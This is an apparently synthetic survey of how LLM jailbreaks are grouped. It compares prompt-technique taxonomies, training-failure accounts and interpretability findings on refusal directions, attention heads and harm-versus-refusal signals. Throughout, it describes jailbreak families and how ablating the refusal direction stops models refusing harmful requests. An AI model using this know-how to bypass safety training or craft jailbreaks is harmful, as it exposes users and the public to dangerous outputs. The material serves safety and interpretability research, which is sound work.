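# Grouping language model jailbreaks by what they do inside the model

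## How jailbreaks are grouped now, and what can be read inside a model

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, learn during safety training to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker changes only the prompt, for example by rewording the request, disguising it or setting it in a story. Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer, but they define success differently. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that some studies count any reply short of an explicit refusal as a success, while others require the reply to do what the request asked for.

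Attackers use several well-known kinds of jailbreak. In persona framing, they ask the model to play a character without rules. In persuasion, they argue, flatter or appeal to authority. In obfuscation, they disguise the wording, for instance with misspellings or an encoding. An optimised suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that an automated search has found to work when added to the end of a request. Other attacks spread the request over several turns of a conversation.

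These families describe what an attacker types, but it is less clear whether they also correspond to different ways a model fails. Researchers have grouped jailbreaks by prompt technique, by the flaw in training that the attack exploits, and, more recently, by what changes inside the model.

### Grouping by prompt technique

One recent scheme came out of a classroom. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by technique. Their taxonomy has seven families:

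- impersonation and fictional scenarios, where the request comes inside a role, a story or a harmless-looking setting;
- privilege escalation, where the prompt claims administrator rights or declares the model already free of its rules;
- persuasion, from logical argument to emotional pressure;
- cognitive overload, where side tasks or sheer length draw processing away from the harmful part;
- encoding and obfuscation, where the attacker distorts the surface of the text;
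- goal conflict, where another instruction pulls against the safety rules;
- data poisoning, which here means planting false premises or escalating content in the conversation, not tampering with training data.

Most conversations had several labels, so the success rate of one family includes the effect of others. The rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for data poisoning. When students asked without using a technique, they succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations.

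A benchmark needs a stricter grouping, because if an attack can sit in two categories, the success rate of each depends on who labelled it. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes shared AI benchmarks, therefore wants every attack in exactly one place. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) presents a tree built for this purpose, with four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves. The later v1.0 benchmark adopts it unchanged. Perturbation covers changes of wording that keep the meaning. Encoding Abuse covers content hidden in an encoding or a rigid format, Overt Carriers covers open instructions to drop the rules (including role play), and Composition & Ordering covers the arrangement of parts within one prompt. An attack that mixes techniques goes in the leaf for its dominant technique.

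The two schemes agree on role play and part ways soon after.

| Technique | Giarrusso and colleagues | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | Impersonation | Overt Carriers |
| Misspellings, swapped characters | Encoding and obfuscation | Perturbation |
| Text encodings | Encoding and obfuscation | Encoding Abuse |
| Optimised suffixes | Encoding and obfuscation, or a separate "automatic" label | Perturbation |
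| Escalation over several turns | Data poisoning | Outside the scheme |

Both groupings are valid. Misspellings and encodings both hide the words, but a human can still read the misspelled version at a glance, and a taxonomist has to decide which of these facts to group by. Other taxonomies use different criteria. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 methods into six categories, largely by how the attacker generates the prompt. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks over several turns by how the attacker organises the harmful goal, for example by escalating within one dialogue or splitting the goal across separate sessions, and allows one method to have several labels.

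The "mechanism-first" MLCommons taxonomy classifies attacks by how they manipulate a model's behaviour when it runs (MLCommons, 2026). "Mechanism" here means the way a prompt gets past the controls. Maple and colleagues write that membership "depends solely on the observable properties of the prompt", and the benchmark assumes an attacker who cannot see the model's weights or internal states. An internal-mechanism criterion instead puts two jailbreaks in the same class when they change the same thing inside the model, however different their text is.

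### Grouping by failure of training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two causes in how models are trained. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, for example by setting rules for the answer that a refusal would break. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse. The standard example is text in an unusual encoding.

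"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests. One attack, which used competing objectives, dictated how the answer should open and succeeded on 22% of the requests with GPT-4. Success fell to 6% when a plain greeting replaced the dictated words, so the content of the instruction mattered. The results of the encoding attack depended on the model's ability, as mismatched generalisation predicts. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, while 91% of the outcomes for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo were unclear, mostly because it could not follow the encoded text.

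One weakness of the account as a way to classify jailbreaks is that a single attack can exploit both causes. The strongest attack on GPT-4 combined techniques from both and succeeded on 94% of the requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) responds by adding a lack of robustness as a third cause and a separate category for mixed attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) keeps the two causes and tests whether attacks that fail individually succeed when combined.

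The classes are also very broad. Role play and prompts that forbid the usual refusal phrases both belong to the competing-objectives class. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so. But it still gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests when the prompt ruled out refusal phrases, so whatever protected it against role play did not fully protect it against another attack in the same class.

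These models were proprietary, so Wei and colleagues could not look inside them. They described their confirmation of the two causes as indirect, and left it to later work to find out whether anyone could interpret the results of safety training mechanistically.

### One new technique, several answers

The choice between these groupings matters when someone must decide whether a new prompt technique is a new kind of failure or another case of a known one. One example is a prompt so long that it approaches the limit of what a model can process. Giarrusso and colleagues already classify such prompts as "context saturation", within cognitive overload. Maple and colleagues use nearly the same case as their example of an attack that might need a new top-level branch. Their procedure is to state what is new about the attack, draft a branch, look for other attacks that rely on the same trick, and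 then re-sort the whole collection with the branch in place. They keep the branch only if it adds explanatory power. On the two-cause account, long prompts would probably count as mismatched generalisation if safety training contained few long inputs, but outsiders rarely know whether it did.

These answers are all defensible, but a developer can't tell from any of them whether safeguards that hold against role play will also hold against long prompts. It would help to know whether the two attacks affect the model's processing in the same way. Both might leave the model's internal signal of harm in place and weaken only the step from that signal to a refusal, or the long prompt might stop the signal from forming.

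Outputs alone seldom settle such a question. In the v1.0 benchmark, the share of unsafe responses across eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but three large models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that this could reflect real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompt, errors in the automated scoring, or refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak rather than the harmful request inside it. Each explanation would produce the same score, but they have very different implications for the next attack.

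### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds one vector for each token, a list of several thousand numbers, and this vector is the token's activation at that layer. Call it x. A layer does not replace x. It computes two contributions and adds them:

x at the next layer = x + attention output + MLP output

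Attention brings in information from the current token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, then works on the current token's vector alone. Both add their output to that vector, and the running sum is called the token's residual stream. A researcher with access to the weights can record the residual stream at any layer, or alter it there and see how the answer changes.

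Chat software wraps each request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the request and the answer. The end-of-instruction position is the last token of the user's request, and the post-instruction position is the last template token before the model answers. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but both of these positions come late enough to draw on the whole request.

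Many researchers suppose that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space: a vector u of length 1, such that an activation lies further along u the more strongly the concept is present. A simple way to find one is difference-in-means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model they studied and averaged the activations of each group at a given layer and token position. With μ for the harmful mean and ν for the harmless mean,

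r = μ − ν  and  u = r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. Every pairing of a layer with a template token after the request gives its own candidate for r. They kept the candidate that performed best on a further 32 instructions of each kind, which meant that removing it bypassed refusals and adding it caused them, with little other change in behaviour.

This selection step is important because the averages only contrast harmful requests with harmless ones. These models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so harm and refusal vary together in the data. The name "refusal direction" therefore rests on r's effect on behaviour.

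Once researchers have a direction, they can compute a few standard quantities with it. In the formulas below, a · b means multiplying the matching entries of vectors a and b and adding up the results.

- Projection, u · x, gives the distance that an activation lies along the direction.
- Cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), compares two vectors by direction and ignores their length. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
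- Steering replaces x with x + αr, where the number α sets the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. Arditi and colleagues used α = 1, at one layer and for every token.
- Ablation replaces x with x − (u · x)u, which removes the component along u and leaves the rest alone. They applied it at every layer and every token.
- A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. In its linear form it estimates the probability of some property as σ(w · x + b), where training sets w and b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

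Probes can also be non-linear. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, built a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They examined both linear and non-linear features of successful prompts, because earlier studies had relied mostly on linear methods. If a jailbreak acts on something that no single direction captures, projecting onto one direction will miss it.

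### A worked example

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), which has length 5, so u = r / 5 = (0.8, 0.6). The projection onto u is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 for the harmful mean and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 for the harmless mean.

Suppose a harmful request has the activation (5, 4), the harmful mean, when asked plainly, and (3, 1) when jailbroken. The jailbroken version's projection is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, which is closer to the harmless mean's projection of 1.4 than to the harmful mean's 6.4. Ablation subtracts 3u = (2.4, 1.8) and leaves (0.6, −0.8), with a projection of zero. Because zero is lower than 1.4, ablation does not turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one, and the result may be a state that the model seldom reaches on ordinary text. Steering instead adds r,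 which moves the harmless mean (1, 1) exactly to the harmful mean (5, 4).

Suppose a second jailbreak moves the same request to (0, 5), where its projection is also 3. The two attacks therefore have the same effect as measured by projection. But the first shifted the activation by (−2, −3) from the starting point and the second by (−5, 1). The cosine similarity of these shifts is only 0.38, so the shifts themselves are rather different.

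In a real model, a cosine of 0.38 would look like a substantial overlap. Models with seven or eight billion parameters commonly use a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A claim that two jailbreaks share a mechanism is hard to assess without knowing which measure it is based on and what value would have counted against it.

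### Correlation and cause

Suppose a researcher finds that role play lowers the projection on the refusal direction and that the model stops refusing. This is only a correlation. The role-play prompt is also longer than the plain request, has a different tone and includes a request for fiction, and any of these differences could change the projection without causing the model to answer. Probes have the same limitation. If a probe can predict from the activations which jailbreaks will succeed, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

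To test whether an activation causes a behaviour, researchers change the activation while holding the prompt fixed and see whether the behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues did this on 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They ablated the refusal direction while the models processed 100 harmful instructions, and added it while the models processed 100 harmless ones. Because a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing harmful, they scored the answers to harmful instructions in two ways, by searching for stock phrases of refusal and by running Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. From these results,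 Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

An experiment of this kind shows that the direction can control refusal, but it doesn't show whether a particular jailbreak works through that direction, which is what a grouping by internal mechanism needs to establish. The obvious test is to restore the projection to its original value while the jailbreak prompt stays the same. In the worked example, the first jailbreak lowered the projection from 6.4 to 3, so the researcher would add 3.4u to the activation and check whether the model refuses again.

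The yoga answer shows why a returning refusal is weak evidence by itself. Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost any request, with or without a jailbreak. The evidence becomes stronger once the researcher shows that the model still answers harmless requests when the same amount is added, and that adding an equal amount of an unrelated direction does not restore the refusal.

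## Grouping by a shared end point: the loss of the refusal signal

The broadest internal-mechanism criterion groups together all jailbreaks that suppress the refusal direction, whether the attacker used role play, an encoding or a string of nonsense. The projection on the refusal direction must fall, and the model must answer because it fell. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) takes the strong form of this view and describes the removal of a single direction as "a general jailbreaking mechanism". More recently, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a proposed defence, links three common automated attacks to one refusal representation.

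Much of this relies on the study by Arditi and colleagues, which identified the refusal direction and introduced the usual method for finding it. Their evidence that the direction controls refusal is much stronger than their evidence that jailbreaks work by suppressing it.

### Choosing and testing the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3). For each model, they used 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions to choose one refusal direction from many candidates.

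Generating full answers for every candidate would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut. Each model family opens most of its refusals with the same few words, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They added up the probability P that the model assigned to the first tokens of those phrases and took the log-odds:

refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

The metric is zero when a refusal is as likely as not, and positive when a refusal is more likely. Each candidate then received three scores:

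- the average metric on harmful instructions after ablating the candidate, where lower is better;
- the average metric on harmless instructions after adding it;
- the amount by which ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

They picked the candidate with the lowest score on harmful instructions, provided that adding it pushed the metric for harmless instructions above zero, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, and the candidate came from the first 80% of the model's layers. They limited the layers because a direction close to the output may represent little more than the word "I" or "As". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing its usual refusal without affecting whatever had led it to refuse.

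On the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, a public test set, ablation cut the share of Llama-3 8B's answers that contained a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. Llama-3 70B, for example, agreed to give irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat and then explained that the Earth is round.

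Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, but to different degrees. On the validation instructions, Llama-3 8B reached an average refusal metric of 7.7, which corresponds to near-certain refusal, while Llama-3 70B reached only 0.13, or slightly better than even odds. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but by this measure their claim that it is sufficient looks weaker for Llama-3 70B, one of the largest models they tested.

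Ablation also did little other damage, so it does not stop refusals simply by breaking the model. On a sample of ordinary text, Llama-3 8B's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.348 to 2.362. Subtracting the direction stopped refusals about as well but raised the error to 2.469, probably because subtraction also pushes the activations for harmless inputs outside their usual range.

These interventions are causal tests of the direction, but none of them involved a jailbreak prompt.

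Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof for such a direction, not a careful study of how best to extract one. They warn that the result may not extend to models they did not test, especially larger ones and the leading proprietary systems. They also say the meaning of the direction is unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation.

One of their side experiments strengthens that last doubt. Base models, which have not had chat or safety training, do not refuse harmful requests. Yet in four base models, harmful instructions produced activations with a high cosine similarity to the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, while harmless instructions produced a low one. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation rather than building the direction from scratch. The name "refusal direction"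 may therefore fit how a chat model uses the representation but not what it represents.

### What an optimised suffix does

The same study includes one experiment on a real jailbreak. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B, each 20 tokens long and optimised for a single harmful behaviour, and found one that worked across a wide range of requests. They then took 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

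At the last token before the answer, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level measured for 128 harmless instructions. The random suffixes were a control for the added text, since any suffix puts more text between the request and the answer and could weaken the refusal signal without optimisation, but they did not have that effect.

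Next they looked for the parts of the model responsible for the drop. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, small units that each select tokens to read from and add their own output to the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a running sum, its projection on the refusal direction u is also a sum:

u · x = u · x₀ + (u · a, summed over all attention heads) + (u · m, summed over all MLPs)

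Here x₀ is the vector a token starts with, a is the output of one head and m is the output of one MLP. The sum includes every head and MLP up to the layer in question, and each term is the direct contribution of one component. The method misses indirect contributions, such as those of an early head that detects something harmful and passes the information to a later head, which writes to the refusal direction.

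The formula also shows how two attacks can reach the same end point by different routes. In the worked example of the previous section, a harmful request had a projection of 6.4. Suppose 0.4 of this came from the starting vector, 3 from one head, 2 from another head and 1 from an MLP. One jailbreak could lower the total to 3 by cutting the two heads' contributions to 0.6 and 1. Another could lower it to 3 by changing only the MLP's contribution, to −2.4. A researcher who measured only the total could not tell these attacks apart.

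In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix sharply reduced these heads' contributions. The heads normally attend mainly to the request, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix. A random suffix did not have this effect on attention. The heads probably write less to the refusal direction because they take in less of the harmful text.

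This result came from a single suffix on a single small model, and Arditi and colleagues say they do not fully explain how suffixes work. Later work supports the part about attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined suffixes from GCG, the best-known automated search method, and located their effect in the few template tokens just before the answer. At those tokens, the suffix dominates the output of attention while the request loses influence, and this dominance is stronger for suffixes that work on more requests. Suppressing it made the jailbreaks less effective, with little loss of the model's usefulness. This is better evidence than a change in attention alone because the intervention acts on the suffix's influence through attention while the attack is in progress.

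### Seven attacks and two heads

Other families of attack seem to move activations in a similar direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* took the average shifts caused by four attacks and compared them, layer by layer, with the reverse of the refusal direction. But similar shifts can come from different components.

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, a study for the USENIX Security Symposium of 2026, looked for those components. They ran seven attacks on five open models: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B, and two sizes of Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama. Their measure differs from the refusal direction. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the results determine which token is likely to come next. Applying the same multiplication to the output c of a single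 component shows which words that component favours. For Llama-2 7B, they compared "Sorry" with "Sure":

refusal score = c · w(Sorry) − c · w(Sure)

where w is the vector for each word. Few components had a large score. One head in layer 21 strongly favoured refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 strongly favoured agreement on safe ones. He and colleagues then scaled the activity of each head, so that 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's average on safe requests.

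| Input to Llama-2 7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Request rewritten inside a routine task (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Encrypted request in a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Prompts refined by a second model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
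| Mutated human-written templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Nested fiction fits the end-point criterion well. The refusal head is almost inactive and the agreement head is fully active, a pattern similar to that of a safe request. GPTFuzz also reduces the refusal head's activity but barely activates the agreement head. GCG and PAIR bring the agreement head close to its maximum but leave the refusal head as active as it is on a plain harmful request.

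In 13 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, the refusal head remained above 85% of its normal level on harmful requests, and He and colleagues acknowledge that GCG caused no decrease in it. Their conclusion that all seven strategies suppress refusal components and enhance affirmation components is therefore too broad. An earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reported that jailbreaks suppress refusal components by 45% on average, but the effect ranged from almost complete suppression to none.

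The table covers only two heads, and the refusal signal could fall through others. The attacks succeeded on only 22% to 45% of requests with the Llama models, and the numbers combine successful and failed attempts. He and colleagues measured what each head contributes but did not switch the heads off, so the study does not establish that these heads determine the outcome.

The result for optimised suffixes appears to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix sharply reduced the contributions of the main refusal heads. The two studies used different models and suffixes, but the difference in measures may matter more. "Sorry" minus "Sure" is a direction defined by output words, and Arditi and colleagues restricted their search to earlier layers to avoid such directions. A suffix could weaken the refusal direction halfway through the model while a later head still pushes the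 output towards "Sorry". When He and colleagues translated the activations for one GCG prompt into words, both "Sure" and "Sorry" were among the five likeliest tokens, and "Sure" came out ahead only in the last few layers. It seems that the refusal signal was still present in that case and the model answered because agreement outweighed it.

The refusal signal can also fade after the model has started to respond. Some prompts led the model to open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. He and colleagues followed an AutoDAN prompt of this type token by token. The refusal head was strongly active at the start, and the model's first words were an apology. The head's activity then fell, and the model began to help. A measurement at the last token of the prompt would have shown a working refusal signal, even though the jailbreak went on to succeed.

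He and colleagues also tested whether changes in the two heads matched changes in the activation as a whole. For each prompt, they compared the probability that a probe assigned to the activation being safe with how far the heads had moved towards their pattern on safe requests. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models, so the heads account for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the probe's result. Prompts that led to an initial refusal fell well below the trend, because the probe still classified their activations as harmful despite a similar change in the heads. They treat the probe as a diagnostic tool and not as evidence of cause.

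### The route through an exam question

A change of format can also lower the refusal signal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. They asked the questions in the original format and in an open-ended version without the options. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time.

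In Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12. The multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Grouping by end point therefore puts the multiple-choice format in the same class as an optimised suffix.

The components involved are different. Epifantsev and colleagues identified the attention heads that contribute most to the choice of an answer letter. Disabling ten of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but 0.05 is still well below the probability of around 0.5 when the prompt did not demand a bare letter.

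The answer-letter heads are in layers 24 to 31, while the drop in the refusal signal appeared at layer 11. Changing a late layer cannot alter an earlier one in the same pass through the prompt, so disabling these heads cannot have restored the signal at layer 11 and must have weakened a competitor closer to the output. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore have causal evidence for competition between the letter and the refusal, but only correlational evidence that the lower signal at layer 11 matters. In Qwen3-8B, the difference in the refusal signal was small and noisy, and disabling the heads did not bring refusal back.

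### Judging by the end point or the route

There is a reasonable case for grouping attacks by their end point. The strongest causal evidence concerns the refusal direction, and researchers can measure the projection of a model's activations onto it in the same way for a suffix, a story or an exam question. The criterion also lets them predict that any new technique that removes enough of the refusal signal will stop a model from refusing, whatever the text looks like.

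Knowing how a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal is more useful for choosing a repair than knowing only that the signal is weak. Limiting how much a suffix can influence attention weakened GCG attacks, but there is no obvious reason for it to help with multiple-choice questions, where the competition comes from attention heads that select a letter. A developer who knew only that both kinds of input end with a weak refusal signal might expect one repair to work for both.

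Grouping jailbreaks by route is difficult because it is unclear how much detail a route should include. Two suffixes may draw attention through slightly different heads, and with enough detail every prompt would have its own mechanism. The groups can also depend on the model. Vicuna 7B has its refusal and agreement heads in the same positions as Llama-2 7B, yet ReNeLLM, which cut the refusal head to 0.38 in Llama, left it at 1.00 in Vicuna. Grouping the attacks by their effect on that head would therefore produce different groups for two closely related models.

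Similar patterns of activity are therefore not enough to show that attacks share a route. Changing the component in question should also make every attack in the group less effective, without weakening attacks outside it. Among the studies here, the work on attention takeover comes closest to showing this, but it concerns a single attack family. For attacks from different families, the evidence for a common end point is stronger than the evidence for a common route, which is a reason to group them provisionally by end point and to expect divisions within that group.

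### Whether the criterion only restates success

A more basic objection is that successful jailbreaks may meet the end-point criterion by definition. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model does not go through with a refusal. If the refusal direction is just the part of the activation that accompanies refusing, a low projection onto it is only a slightly earlier measurement of the fact that the model did not refuse. Grouping jailbreaks by this end point would then reveal little about how they work.

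Some features of the research make this objection harder to dismiss. Arditi and colleagues selected their direction by its effect on the probability of words such as "I cannot", so they chose it for its connection to refusal. *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images* (2025), which reports similar shifts for attacks on models that also process images, calculated the shifts for several attacks only from prompts that had already got past refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on more varied refusal openings can spread its refusal activations over more dimensions and make ablation less effective. This suggests the direction partly reflects the stock phrases a model learned to use when refusing.

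The best reply is that the direction is causal. Ablating it makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which would not happen if the projection only recorded the outcome. Ablation also does more than block certain phrases, since a Llama-3 8B model without the direction repeated a standard refusal sentence word for word when Arditi and colleagues asked it to. The base models are further evidence that the signal is distinct from the behaviour, because they showed a strong signal on harmful requests without refusing them.

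Timing provides some further support. In the suffix study, the signal was already low at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced a word, so it cannot have fallen because the model had started to comply. The suffix could still lower the signal and separately raise the probability of agreement. In the AutoDAN example, by contrast, the refusal head weakened only after the model had begun to answer.

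The criterion is therefore not trivial, but the causal reply shows only that losing the signal is one way to stop refusal, not that any particular jailbreak works this way. Arditi and colleagues did not try restoring the signal with their suffix in place, so their evidence about the suffix is well controlled but still correlational.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a restoration test for the prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer. In an early result, replacing the activation at one position restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did substituting the average activation from harmless prompts. Refusal therefore returned because the replacement disrupted the attack rather than because it restored information about harm.

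Better results came from a more specific intervention, which transplanted the model's own refusing state into the attacked run. This restored refusal in 74% of cases, while a random change of the same size restored it in none. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 6 percentage points. The intervention worked with the full state but not with the single refusal direction. The prefill attack therefore seems to displace something the model needs in order to refuse, and the direction that defines the end-point class does not capture enough of it. Attacks that succeed while the refusal signal stays high would be an even clearer exception to the criterion.

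## Grouping by which signal is suppressed: recognising harm or refusing it

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request in at least two ways. It may not recognise the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. Grouping jailbreaks by their end point can't separate these cases, because the refusal signal may be low in both.

A finer criterion uses two signals, one for whether the request is harmful and one for whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers often say that a model "recognises" harm, which here means only that its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A jailbreak can leave each signal in place or suppress it, so there are four possible classes:

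- the harm signal survives and the refusal signal falls;
- both signals fall;
- the harm signal falls and the refusal signal survives;
- both survive, and the model answers because something else outweighs the refusal.

Grouping jailbreaks by whether they suppress the recognition of harm or the refusal only works if the two are separate inside the model. Arditi and colleagues' method can't show that, because harm and refusal vary together in their data.

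### Requests that models get wrong

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, got round this problem by using the models' mistakes, where refusal doesn't match the harmfulness of the request. Models sometimes answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", a financial trading strategy.

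They studied the open chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They began by leaving out the chat template tokens that normally follow a request. Without these tokens, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The models still read the full request, so the template tokens themselves seem to contribute to refusal.

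This led them to compare the end-of-instruction position with the post-instruction position. At each one, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre and the activations of accepted harmless requests to get another. They then checked which centre a new activation x was closer to:

s(x) = cos(x, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, centre of accepted harmless requests)

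A positive value puts x on the harmful side. At the end-of-instruction position, harmful requests that the model had answered still fell mostly on the harmful side, and harmless requests that it had refused fell mostly on the harmless side. At the post-instruction position the pattern reversed, and requests fell on the same side as others that had received the same response. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model refuses it. Zhao and colleagues also tested the neighbouring tokens, but only the end-of-instruction position sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

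To get a single number for each signal, they averaged over the model's layers:

harmfulness score = average of [ cos(x, harmful centre) − cos(x, harmless centre) ], with x from the end-of-instruction position

refusal score = average of [ cos(x, refused centre) − cos(x, accepted centre) ], with x from the post-instruction position

The paper calls these scores the model's beliefs, although they measure relative similarity. On Llama 2, the two scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly. Harmless requests that the model refused had low harmfulness scores, while many harmful requests that it answered still had positive ones.

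### Steering with a question about harm

The difference between the centres of the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end-of-instruction position gives a harmfulness direction. The same calculation for refused and accepted requests at the post-instruction position gives a refusal direction. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, small but probably more than chance would produce. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues report that the activations of refused requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those of accepted requests had −0.14.

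Two directions can point different ways and still have the same function. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in 94% of cases at its best layer, and the refusal direction in 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. Because recognising harm and refusing lead to the same output, testing on ordinary requests can't show whether the directions differ in function.

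Zhao and colleagues' solution was the reply-inversion test, which asks for a yes when the request is harmful:

1. Take a request and add the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?"
2. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Run the model without steering, to confirm that it says "No" to harmless requests and "Certainly" to harmful ones.
4. Add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the answer flips.

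The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

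Zhao and colleagues emphasise that adding the two directions to a harmless request had opposite results. This contrast is not very informative by itself, because a harmless request that stays at "No" looks the same as one on which the steering did nothing. The subtraction results are more informative. Subtracting the refusal direction led to "Certainly" whether or not the request was harmful, as one would expect if the direction mainly controls whether an answer opens with a negative or an affirmative word. The harmfulness direction changed the answer in line with what the question was about.

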